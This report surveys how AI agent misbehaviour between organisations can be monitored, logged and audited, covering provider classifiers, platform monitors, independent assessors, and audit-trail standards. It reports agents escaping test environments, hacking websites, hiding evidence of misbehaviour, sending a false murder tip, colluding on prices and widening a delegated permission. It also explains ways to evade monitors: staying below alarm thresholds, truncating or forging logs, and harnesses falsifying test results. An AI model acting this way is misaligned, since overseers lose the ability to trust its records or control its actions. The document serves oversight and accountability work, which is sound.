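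Monitoring during a run can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. But METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 that found new vulnerabilities in AI companies' internal monitoring. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the monitoring at Anthropic and then, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If so, even the deployer's own trace may be incomplete.

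Companies have so far decided for themselves which of these findings to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing cases where its models act against their developers' intentions, together with six reports from the previous six months. These disclosures mostly concern developers' own models, so they do not help a company that suspects a supplier's agent of lying to it.

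### Counterparties and outsiders

A counterparty sees everything an agent sends it, which is often enough to notice that something is wrong. It can refuse a deal or block the agent without anyone's permission. But it may profit from the agent's mistake. The airline in the flight example has no commercial reason to ask whether the customer wanted business class, and it might have to give a refund if it asked.

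The Philadelphia police were a counterparty without knowing it. The same could happen to any organisation with a public web form. Checking the message more carefully might not have helped, because people also send vague and mistaken tips.

Outsiders are in a worse position to look, because they have no record of the exchange. A shopper who pays too much because of tacit collusion sees only one price. Someone questioned by detectives because of a false tip might learn only that the police had received information. Outsiders have a strong motive to pursue the matter, so their complaints are a useful source of leads. But their evidence is usually about the outcome, and somebody else has to connect it to an agent.

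### Model providers

A company that runs a language model can see some things that no deployer can, because it may serve agents on several sides of a deal. It could check a selling agent's claim about a rival offer against that agent's context, or notice that three accounts were each asking for one part of a phishing campaign.

A rough calculation shows how often a provider might have such a view. Suppose three providers are equally popular and each company chooses independently. Two companies then share a provider one time in three. Among the three agents in the flight example, at least two share a provider 7 times in 9, but all three do so only once in 9. With five agents, all five share one only once in 81. Unequal market shares raise these figures. If one provider has 60% of the market and the others 20% each, all three agents in the flight example share a provider 23% of the time. So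 some agents in a chain should often share a provider, but a single provider should rarely see the whole chain, at least when the chain is long.

Even the developer of a popular model may not have this view. Some customers reach a model through a cloud company, which may hold the text instead of the developer. When a deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no provider sees anything.

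A provider can investigate later only if it still has the text. In 2025, OpenAI's policy for developers was to keep the text for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though approved customers could choose to have their content left out of those logs. The Google provision that Chan and colleagues cite had a limit of 72 hours. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip. If a customer's agent had sent that tip under either limit, the provider's copy would have been gone by then.

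Zero-retention contracts make such a search impossible. A provider can still check each request as it passes through, as Anthropic's classifier does in the company's own tests, and keep the result without the text. In 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to keep its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Stored results might later show that several accounts had triggered the same warning, but investigators could no longer read what the agents had said. The results also would not help with misbehaviour that looks harmless at the time, which is most of what the previous section described.

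Providers look across their customers' accounts for misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. Anthropic investigated for ten days and closed accounts as it identified them.

That investigation concerned hacking, which the provider's rules prohibit and its security staff know how to recognise. Misbehaviour between companies is often neither clearly prohibited nor easy to recognise. An agent that declines to cut its price, for example, breaks no obvious rule. To find a false claim in a negotiation, a provider would have to compare two customers' confidential information, and many customers would be appalled to learn that it did so routinely.

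Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate" in the 2025 campaign and had worked with the authorities. The decision about whom to tell was easier in the 2026 incidents, because the agents were Anthropic's own and it had no customer to protect. A provider that finds a customer's agent deceiving a supplier faces a harder choice, because warning the supplier would reveal the customer's business and probably lose the account. The provider loses nothing by staying silent, since the supplier is unlikely ever to find out. Unless the provider has a duty to warn, the supplier depends on its goodwill.

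A provider's ability to see across customers is also dangerous. A provider that can read both sides' price limits could favour one side or use the information in its own products. It could even become the hub of a cartel, the role that Clark and Ershov discuss for pricing-software vendors. Its view is therefore best suited to detecting serious and clearly defined misuse, where searching customers' text is easiest to justify.

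### Payment networks

Card schemes and banks see payments to many merchants from many buyers, whichever model the agents use. This makes them good at noticing a sudden burst of purchases or the same payee appearing in unrelated complaints. They can also decline a payment before it goes through.

Payment networks are much less useful when the payment itself is ordinary, as it was for the business-class ticket, and they cannot judge whether a price results from collusion. They also cannot see exchanges that involve no money, such as the murder tip. Because they earn fees on the payments they approve, they have some reason to approve doubtful ones, although they also lose money and trust when there is fraud.

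### A monitor run by the platform

If agents from many companies meet in one marketplace, the operator can watch their interactions directly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest case for this arrangement in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that groups of agents can collude or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from testing each agent. Their more distant concern is that a network of specialised agents might together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, without any single agent having it.

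Both problems arise in the interactions between agents, so Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring those interactions. Agents would trade inside a controlled market. Each would have an identifier that cannot be forged, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and the market would record transactions and decisions in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. An agent created by another agent would be traceable to the same owner. An investigator could then trace a harmful outcome back through the recorded transactions and decisions, which the separate databases in the flight example do not allow.

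Software would watch the ledger for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking most of a resource, money moving in circles, or supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together. The response would depend on severity: the operator might first raise the cost of transactions for a few very active agents, and in an emergency could pause all non-essential activity. Agents that take on risky work might also have to deposit a bond, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

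The thresholds would have to be secret and change over time. Otherwise an agent could keep its activity just below the level that triggers an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a financial audit, in which the company does not know exactly what the auditor will check.

The scheme is appealing because it replaces a question about what happens inside a model with one about visible transactions. Transactions are clearly the right place to look for tacit collusion, because the operator has every seller's prices and no individual seller does. The scheme would help less with covert coordination, because two agents can agree on a plan elsewhere and then trade normally. The operator sees an agent's reasons only if the market's rules require the agent to record them.

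There are serious objections, some of which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls the monitor can exclude a company from the market or read its rivals' business. The paper warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and turn it into a weapon. It suggests several independent overseers with authority to investigate and intervene. That would help, but each overseer would need access to the same sensitive records.
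- **Commercial self-interest.** The paper is mostly about how a market should work and less about who would own it. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales can earn more when its sellers collude, provided that sales do not fall too far. It may also hesitate to suspend its largest customer. An operator that sells its own goods or agents in the market has a further conflict.
- **Cost.** Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will command higher prices, but they accept that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.
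- **Leakage.** The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every connection to the outside world is a way around the controls. The paper asks for human approval of consequential actions and concedes that people may be unable to keep up.

Nobody has yet run such a market. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the measures as undeveloped and report no trial of the whole design. The proposal therefore shows what an operator could monitor, but gives much less evidence of whether the operator would catch enough misbehaviour to justify the power it would hold.

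Something like a platform already exists on a smaller scale. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers that build or host agents for other companies through services such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents. A supplier that hosts the agents on both sides of a deal might have access to their tool calls as well as their messages. If it also provides the model, it has two of the widest views in the table and the conflicts of interest that come with each.

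### Independent assessors

An outside assessor can examine evidence that a company will not publish, then report a conclusion. In principle, this suits companies that want to protect trade secrets. How much the assessor learns depends on the terms of access, which changed quickly during 2026.

In July 2026, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate why AI agents had violated people's intentions. METR says the outline covers the questions an investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. That year, METR also briefly investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. It says it examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

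On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

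A review published five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done for METR under an earlier agreement that gave much narrower access. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the underlying systems directly. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed the terms. If an assessment includes no such statement, readers cannot tell whether the company removed the worst findings.

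OpenAI made similar arrangements in November, when it signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but considers them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce, one of the four assessors, describes its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks and examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

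Evaluators need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings do not affect the company's decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for such audits, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This objection is strongest for predictions about future models. An inspector can much more easily check whether an agent sent a particular message last July.

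Even a modest outside review can be useful because it prompts an organisation to recheck its own records. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident when staff went back through their records to prepare files for METR, before METR had examined them.

Each of these arrangements gives an assessor access to one laboratory, and none covers a process shared between organisations. A METR employee inside Anthropic might read everything that a Claude agent did in a negotiation, but would need the other company's permission to find out whether that company's agent had told the truth. For the flight booking, the assessor would need three agreements, probably with different limits on what it could copy or publish. Assessors also depend on companies for access and sometimes for free use of their models, which affects how far others can rely on their findings.

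### Public authorities

The law can give a public authority the right to demand records from several companies at once, an advantage no one else in the table has. Unless it uses that right, it usually sees only public data and whatever companies choose to tell it. For example, the White House and the agencies that ran the affected government websites learned of the incidents on those sites from Anthropic.

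Authorities can also gather their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute was the deployer in those tests, so it had the transcripts. Such tests can show what a model tends to do, but not what a particular company's agent did to a customer.

An authority may have conflicts of interest too. It might want to attract AI companies to its country, or use the same models in its own offices. It may also be the injured party, as the Philadelphia police were, which gives it a good reason to investigate but makes it less suitable as a neutral judge.

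The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls on developers, deployers, evaluators, regulators and others to work together on standard agent identifiers, continuous monitoring and ways to report incidents before they spread. The recommendations are sensible, but with so many parties involved, each can reasonably expect another to do the monitoring. An authority could notice a pattern that the companies had missed only if somebody received the reports and had the staff to compare them.

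### Where nobody runs the market

An open environment has no platform operator to observe the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, argues that current trends lead to such an environment, in the form of a very large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. A controlled market would have to attract agents away from that economy, and the agents most in need of monitoring would have the least reason to move.

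Consumers' agents make this harder. Reid and colleagues note that people are starting to send general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw to deal with companies' customer service. A company normally has to persuade its risk and compliance staff before using such an agent, but a consumer can just install one. The deployer may then be a person who keeps no useful logs and doesn't know that the agent has done anything wrong.

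In such a setting, the remaining observers are the counterparty, the model provider and, if money changes hands, the payment network. Companies can agree to share warnings or adopt common identifiers, but the agreement gives them no view of someone who never joins it.

The murder tip came through an open environment of this kind. The form was public, and the police and Anthropic had not agreed on any rules for agents using it. The truth came out because the deployer was a large AI developer that had kept the trace for ten weeks, searched it and decided to tell the police. If a hobbyist had run the same agent, the model provider might have been the only other party with the evidence, perhaps for only a few days. If the hobbyist had run a downloaded model on their own computer, the police would have had no one to ask about what looked like a spam message.

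## Joining records kept by different organisations

An investigator who obtained every company's log for the flight would still have to work out which entries belong to the same booking. A shared label can solve this if each request carries it from the start and every company that handles the request records the label in its own log.

The most detailed design of this kind is still an individual draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, who also supplied the flight example. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to hold a session on the subject, which is the usual first step towards a working group. The IETF declined in July, and the two engineers published a revised draft in September.

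An auditor uses the architecture to establish what happened in an interaction after it has ended. It does not cover stopping a bad purchase while it is under way.

### How the architecture works

1. **Each party writes its own records.** The draft sorts them into four types. *Interaction records* hold the user's prompts and approvals, *delegation records* the authority that one agent passes to another, and *action records* what happened where an action took effect, such as the airline's booking system. *Authorisation transition records* note every change in what an agent may do, for example when a user approves a purchase or a permission expires.
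2. **An audit context travels with each request.** This is a small bundle of identifiers. It names the whole job, the event that led to this request, the agent that is acting and the party it acts for. It can travel in the header of a web request or inside an *access token*, the digital pass that an agent shows to a service.
3. **The recipient copies the identifiers into its own records.** If it calls a further agent, it sends the context on and names its own event as the new cause.
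4. **The records go into an audit store.** An attestation service may vouch for the software that produced a record, and a transparency log may vouch that the record existed at a certain time. Both are optional.
5. **An auditor collects the records later.** The auditor puts them in order with the help of the identifiers, then compares what the agents did with what the user asked for and allowed.

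The matching depends on every participant using the same identifiers in the same way, because no central computer does it. This is cheap, but one careless company can break the chain of linked records for everyone else.

### The flight booking as linked records

The five records below have invented content and follow the style of the draft's examples, whose field names are placeholders. All five carry the same job identifier, `trip-77`.

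| Record | Caused by | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` (intent) | – | User's app | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 March" |
| `auth-1` (authorisation) | `int-1` | User's app | The user allows the purchase of one economy ticket |
| `del-1` (delegation) | `auth-1` | User's agent | The agency's agent may buy one economy ticket |
| `del-2` (delegation) | `del-1` | Agency's agent | The airline's agent may issue one ticket in any class |
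| `act-1` (purchase) | `del-2` | Airline | Received: order for one ticket, any class. Issued: business class, non-cancellable |

Written out as data, the fourth record might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "agency-agent",
  "delegatee": "airline-agent",
  "scope": ["issue one ticket, any class"]
}
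```

The `trace_id` shows that the record belongs to this trip, and the `parent_id` shows which earlier event led to it. An auditor can start with the ticket and follow the parents back to the user's request. Each agent's permission should be the same as the one before it or narrower. Here the permission covers one economy ticket in `auth-1` and `del-1`, but any class in `del-2`. So the agency's agent dropped the restriction, while the user's agent passed the request on correctly and the airline sold what the agency had ordered. The user therefore knows to ask the agency for a refund.

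The airline's record contains the order as the airline received it, so the agency can't later change "any class" to "economy" in `del-2` without contradicting a document that another company holds.

The records show that the agency's agent dropped the restriction, but only the agent's trace could show whether it did so by mistake or because business class pays more commission.

The check also depends on someone having turned "cheap" into "economy", a condition that software can compare. If the user had approved "a cheap ticket" and both agents had passed on those words, the records would not show any permission widening, and the auditor would have to decide what counts as cheap.

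### When one link is missing

Suppose the agency's software creates a new job identifier when it contacts the airline and leaves the `parent_id` in `del-2` empty. The airline copies the new identifier, as it should. The five records now form two groups. The first shows that the user wanted an economy ticket and that the user's agent told the agency so. The second shows that the agency ordered a ticket in any class and that the airline issued one in business class.

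An investigator who had both groups of records could probably match them by the passenger's name. But the name would show only that the records concern the same traveller, not which instruction the agency's agent was following. The agency could say that the order was a response to a second message, in which the user's agent accepted any class. With the link, the agency's own record, written before anyone complained, would list `del-1` as the reason for the order.

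The loss is worse for goods that have no name on them. An investigator tracing a pallet of printer paper might not even be able to match the order to the request.

A link between records can go missing without any bad intent. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing authorisation methods assume only a few hand-overs and a single trust domain, meaning systems under one authority. A booking that passes through three companies' agents breaks the single-domain assumption.

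### Signatures, hash chains and transparency logs

Identifiers join records, but they don't stop anyone from altering them. The audit architecture relies on older cryptographic techniques for that.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, one that the agency keeps secret and one that it publishes. The agency's software computes the signature from the record and the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the record. If the agency later changes "any class" to "economy", the old signature no longer matches. However, the agency can sign the new version too, and the signatures alone don't show which version came first.

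A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the first entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the second. To hide the edit, they have to rewrite every later entry, because each rewrite changes the hash that the next entry must contain. Signatures on the entries prevent an outsider from doing this, but the company that owns both the log and the signing key can still do it.

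A *transparency log* takes away that sole control. A separate operator adds each signed statement to a list that can only grow, and returns a receipt that proves the statement's place in the list. If the agency registered `del-2` on the day of the booking, it could not pass off a different version as the registered one in a later dispute. Auditors can also check that the operator shows everyone the same history. In case the operator is compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

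The agency can keep the text and send the log only a hash. This protects the content, but the receipt still shows that an interaction took place and when.

*Attestation* provides evidence about the software and machine that produced a record. In the weakest form, the agency signs a statement about its own agent. In a stronger form, the computer produces evidence of what software was running and how it was configured, and an outside service checks that evidence. None of these techniques ensures that the entries in a record are true.

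### Tying an agent to a company and a user

The name "agency-agent" in a record is of little use if the airline can't verify that the agent belongs to the agency. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to verify this with existing standards. It has more official backing than the audit architecture because an IETF working group has adopted it. The group has continued the text under a new name, usually shortened to AIMS ("agent identity management system").

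Each agent receives exactly one identifier, unique within its company's trust domain, and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a secret key. The agent uses the key to prove its identity, so an impostor who knew only the identifier would fail. The language model must never have access to the credentials, because a prompt injection could trick it into revealing them.

A record should also show whom the agent was acting for. In the AIMS text, an access token names the agent and the user separately, but not all systems do this. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* warns that agents may use tokens issued under a user's identity, so that the log appears to show the user acting in person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), also argues that agents should act visibly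 on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. The difference could decide the traveller's refund, because a log showing that the traveller personally chose business class would count against the claim.

Identity is harder to establish between companies because each runs its own authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent trade its current token for a signed grant, then present the grant to the other company's server to receive a token that works there. The second server has to trust the first, so the method suits companies with an existing agreement much better than strangers in an open environment.

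The chain also weakens wherever a service accepts an API key, a fixed password for software. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys unsuitable because they do not identify whoever uses them and usually stay valid for a long time. An airline that accepted one would know that somebody had the agency's key, but not which agent had used it.

Companies that host agents for others have a related problem, because a single customer may run many copies of an agent and a record that names only the platform does not distinguish between them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic, adapts the AIMS approach to such platforms.

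### Where to keep the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer an auditing service that is independent of the agents it covers. They argue that an agent's records of itself may be useful but can't settle a dispute with a third party. In the flight example, the user's side and all three companies would send their records to one outside store, and an auditor would need to approach only one organisation. The store's operator would also hold records of the prompts, offers and business relationships of everyone who used the store. It would have much the same power as the marketplace operator that Tomašev and colleagues worry about.

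In the draft's alternative, each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already use. The agency would then hold copies of the user's agent's records of their exchange, and the airline would hold copies from the agency. Neither side of an exchange could change its account unnoticed. But the user's agent and the airline never deal with each other directly, so neither would automatically receive the other's records. The draft acknowledges that this arrangement requires more trust in each agent's operator than an independent store would.

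*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a third arrangement, in which the organisation that receives a request writes and keeps the log.

| Design | Who controls writing | Who controls reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside store | Each party supplies its records; the operator stores them | The operator, under rules the draft leaves open | One organisation holds everyone's business |
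| A store at each party, with copies to the other side | Each party | Each company, for its own records and the copies it receives | Nobody holds the whole chain |
| ATI's log at each organisation | The receiving organisation | The receiving organisation | The owner can rewrite it |

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow companies to combine the two arrangements and to add a transparency log to either. A sensible combination for the flight might be a separate store at each company, with hashes in an outside log. The companies would keep their business data private but could not change it later without detection. An auditor would still need each company's permission.

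### What the tests of Agent Trust Infrastructure measured

Kühlewind and Birkholz report no trial of their architecture. ATI is further along, with working software and test results.

Organisations that use ATI have no common authority. Each runs its own *certificate authority*, which issues signed identity certificates to its agents and can vouch only for them. Two organisations need to exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities before their agents can deal with each other. The monitor checks the sender's certificate before a request reaches the agent's language model, and verifies that an agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions. It also applies fixed rules to every tool call, such as a ban on changing another organisation's data.

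The log entry for an allowed action records the agent, the model, the time and the tool. It includes a hash of what the agent sent to the tool, but not the text itself. The organisation signs each entry, and the entries form a hash chain.

The researchers simulated eight organisations with university offices such as admissions and financial aid, each staffed by five agents, and ran attacks on two of the organisations. They planned to try each of 14 kinds of attack 75 times, with three repetitions for every combination of five language models and five wordings. With no defences, 43% of attempts failed, often because the model itself refused. With all the checks on, 84% failed. For the 11 attacks run at every stage, the failure rate rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible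 next to a model's response time.

The improvement came from stopping attacks that a fixed rule can recognise. The monitor stopped every attempt that used a swapped model, an expired certificate or altered instructions. It barely affected prompt injection, where 52% of attempts failed with the checks on and 51% without them. Most of the models were small ones from 2024, so the 43% is weak evidence of how current models would behave without defences. The effectiveness of the fixed checks should depend much less on the model.

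These figures show that the monitor can block attacks, but not that investigators can join separate logs. All eight organisations in the simulation ran inside one program and wrote to one shared log. ATI proposes a separate log for each organisation in real use but has not tested this.

A brief test of the log itself detected changes to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or hash, as well as forged signatures. It missed deletions from the end of the log because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also notes that someone with the organisation's signing key could create a complete false history that passes every check. Outside witnesses or a transparency log would help with both problems, but the prototype has neither.

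Two further gaps affect the flight booking. First, ATI's entries don't yet record who delegated to whom, so the link between `del-1` and `del-2` would be missing. Second, the log can flag a pattern only if it contains all of it. In the tests, it flagged a single request that read private data from two offices. If the offices had belonged to two companies with separate logs, each log would have shown one ordinary read.

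### What current protocols record

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Two of the changes in the version released in July 2026 affect record-keeping.

MCP's maintainers have marked its logging feature, which lets a tool send log messages to the agent's application, for eventual removal. It will work for at least another year, but new products shouldn't adopt it. The protocol also no longer has sessions. Each request stands alone and carries the name and version of the software that sent it. Developers wanted this change because it makes large services easier to run, but a tool's operator can no longer use MCP's session number to group an agent's calls.

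A different identifier can serve that purpose. The new Model Context Protocol specification defines where a request should carry *trace context*, a general web standard for following a request through several systems. Trace context includes one number for the whole job and another for the step that made the call, much like `trace_id` and `parent_id`. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers can use it to follow a tool call from the agent's application through the tool to whatever the tool calls next, and view the result as a single tree.

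That tree appears in one monitoring system. If the agency and the airline use separate systems, both branches will carry the same number, but each organisation will see only its own branch until somebody compares them.

A2A, Google's protocol for agents that talk to each other, leaves tracing to companies' established practices. Because it runs over ordinary web connections, standard monitoring software can add trace context to its messages. Openlayer, which sells such software, documents how this lets the calling and answering agents share one trace number.

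Joined records of A2A messages would still leave out the agents' reasons, because the A2A specification's principle of "opaque execution" lets agents withhold their plans.

The AIMS text sets out what a log should contain at a minimum. Its logs must last and must reveal tampering, and an entry must include:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
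- the requested action and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that connects related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission, and the reason

It also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a task's whole chain across services. But, as another IETF draft points out, it doesn't define a common record format, so two companies could both comply and still produce logs that software can't readily combine.

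The table shows which of the facts from the flight example each approach would preserve.

| Fact | Trace context | AIMS minimum | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events belong to one job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which event led to this one | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Which agent acted, and for whom | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the user originally asked for | No | Not required | Yes |
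| What authority one agent passed to the next | No | Not required | Yes |

The last row matters most for the refund, since the fault lies in the authority that the agency's agent passed on. Only the untried design would record that authority by default. Companies can log more than the minimum, and some surely do. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's important actions to a human, keep those actions within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards.

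### Who may read the joined records

Kühlewind and Birkholz say that stores should keep important records for "an authorized auditor", but they don't say who grants the authorisation. The auditor may belong to a separate organisation. They list a standard way for auditors to search the records, with access controls, as possible future work.

The paper's privacy section is mainly about limiting what readers can learn. The concern is justified, because an audit context reveals who took part earlier in the chain and roughly how large the job is. An airline could use it to study how an agency finds its customers. One proposed remedy is to replace the list of earlier participants with a code when the context leaves a company, so that only that company can translate it. This protects the agency's business and its customers, but it also lets the agency prevent an investigator at the airline from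 learning who was behind the order.

The AIMS text says even less about who may read the logs. It tells companies to keep logs for as long as their own security policy requires. Its privacy advice covers what access tokens reveal and how much of them to log. For other privacy matters, it refers to the standards it builds on. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* warns that its logs may expose relationships between organisations, but leaves access controls for later work.

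Engineers have good reason to leave open who may read the records, because the same standard might serve a bank, a hospital and a travel agency, and no single rule about readers would suit all three. But a company could adopt any of these designs in full and still refuse every request to see its records. The traveller might know the number `trip-77` but have no right to read the two records, at the agency and the airline, that would settle the refund.

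## What joined records can and cannot prove

Suppose the traveller obtains all five records for `trip-77` and they are consistent with each other. They show that the agency's agent turned a permission for one economy ticket into an order for a ticket in any class. The agency replies that this was a single mistake and that its agents respect customers' limits. The agency must make this reply more precise before anyone can check it against records.

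### Making a claim checkable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a rule from professional auditing. Four things have to be fixed before anyone reads a record:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

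A checkable claim might be "Every order our agents sent to an airline in March stayed within the customer's permission, as version 3 of our booking policy requires." "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check, and "our agents respect customers' limits" is little better. Fixing the scope in advance also stops the agency from later excluding an awkward order.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

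In Zhao's worked example, a firm says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable version of this claim is that, before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment. Three systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

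| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| To an approved recipient | All three systems agree on recipient and attachment; the approval came first | Complied |
| To a press address | The gateway delivered it. The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| With no approval reference | The server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
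| Missing from the agent's log | The gateway shows a fourth email where the agent's signed log lists three. A person may have used the same account | Undecidable |

The press email alone contradicts the claim. Even without that email, the claim would be unsupported until someone matched every delivery in the gateway's log to an approval. The verdict also does not establish intent. Whoever confirmed the press email may well have wanted to send it, but the firm's policy required an approval from the server. Zhao made up the records for teaching and has not tested the method.

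### Three conditions that agents add

An agent often writes the only record of what it did, and sometimes the only record of its permission to do it. Zhao therefore adds three conditions to ordinary audit practice.

*Coverage* means that someone other than the audited party has a record that every relevant action must reach. Without it, an auditor who has only the agent's log cannot tell whether the log is complete. Suppose the log for March lists three approved emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth without approval and left it out. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that answers "supported" will be wrong in one of them, and the only safe answer is "undecidable".

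*Authorisation* has to cover the details that determine an action's effect. Permission to send email does not show that anyone approved sending this file to this recipient. The minimum log entry in the AIMS text from the previous section includes the requested action but not these details. An airline could meet that minimum by logging "issue ticket" without the class, which is the one fact the traveller needs.

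*Completeness* is separate from integrity. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but if an email was never logged, all the checks still pass.

Contradicting a claim is therefore easier than supporting it, because one proven exception is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires evidence about every action in scope.

### How a second record performs in tests

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to have a second writer for an agent's trace. In all 16 agent frameworks studied, the only writer was the *harness*, the software that runs the agent's loop and calls its tools, so an outsider had nothing to check the trace against.

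In 28 runs, researchers made a harness leave out a reply from the model or invent a sentence. The harness's own hash chain detected none of these false records. Gaps also occurred without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model.

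Careful reading did not reliably distinguish altered records from genuine ones. The best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the genuine ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%.

The researchers then kept a ledger outside the harness to log the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. Software compared the two accounts in both directions. On runs where the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

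A second record can also be wrong. In another experiment, a harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. Only the process log, which held the test's real exit code, showed that the test had failed. This could easily happen between companies. If an airline's system falsely reports to the agency's agent that economy is sold out, the agency's trace will contain the same false information.

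The ledger also proves little if its operator rewrites it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copies are a useful check on the ledger, but they aren't available for customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep the text.

### When the records belong to different firms

In the email example, one firm owns all three systems. The independent writers are other teams in that firm, and the auditor gets their logs on request. Zhao's proofs assume that these writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Neither assumption is safe between companies, because a counterparty that keeps a log also has a stake in the result.

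The airlines hold the independent record of what the agency ordered in March, and the customers' agents hold the record of what it was allowed to order. An investigator can contradict the agency's claim that all its March orders were allowed by comparing one customer's permission with one airline's copy of the order, but supporting the claim requires these records from every customer and every airline. If the agency deals with 40 airlines and one refuses to open its log, the claim can't be settled even if the other 39 logs show no violations, so an honest agency may be unable to clear its name.

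The agency could dispute even the contradiction by saying that the customer later agreed to any class. To rule this out, someone has to show that the user's app logged every permission, and that app is on the complainant's side.

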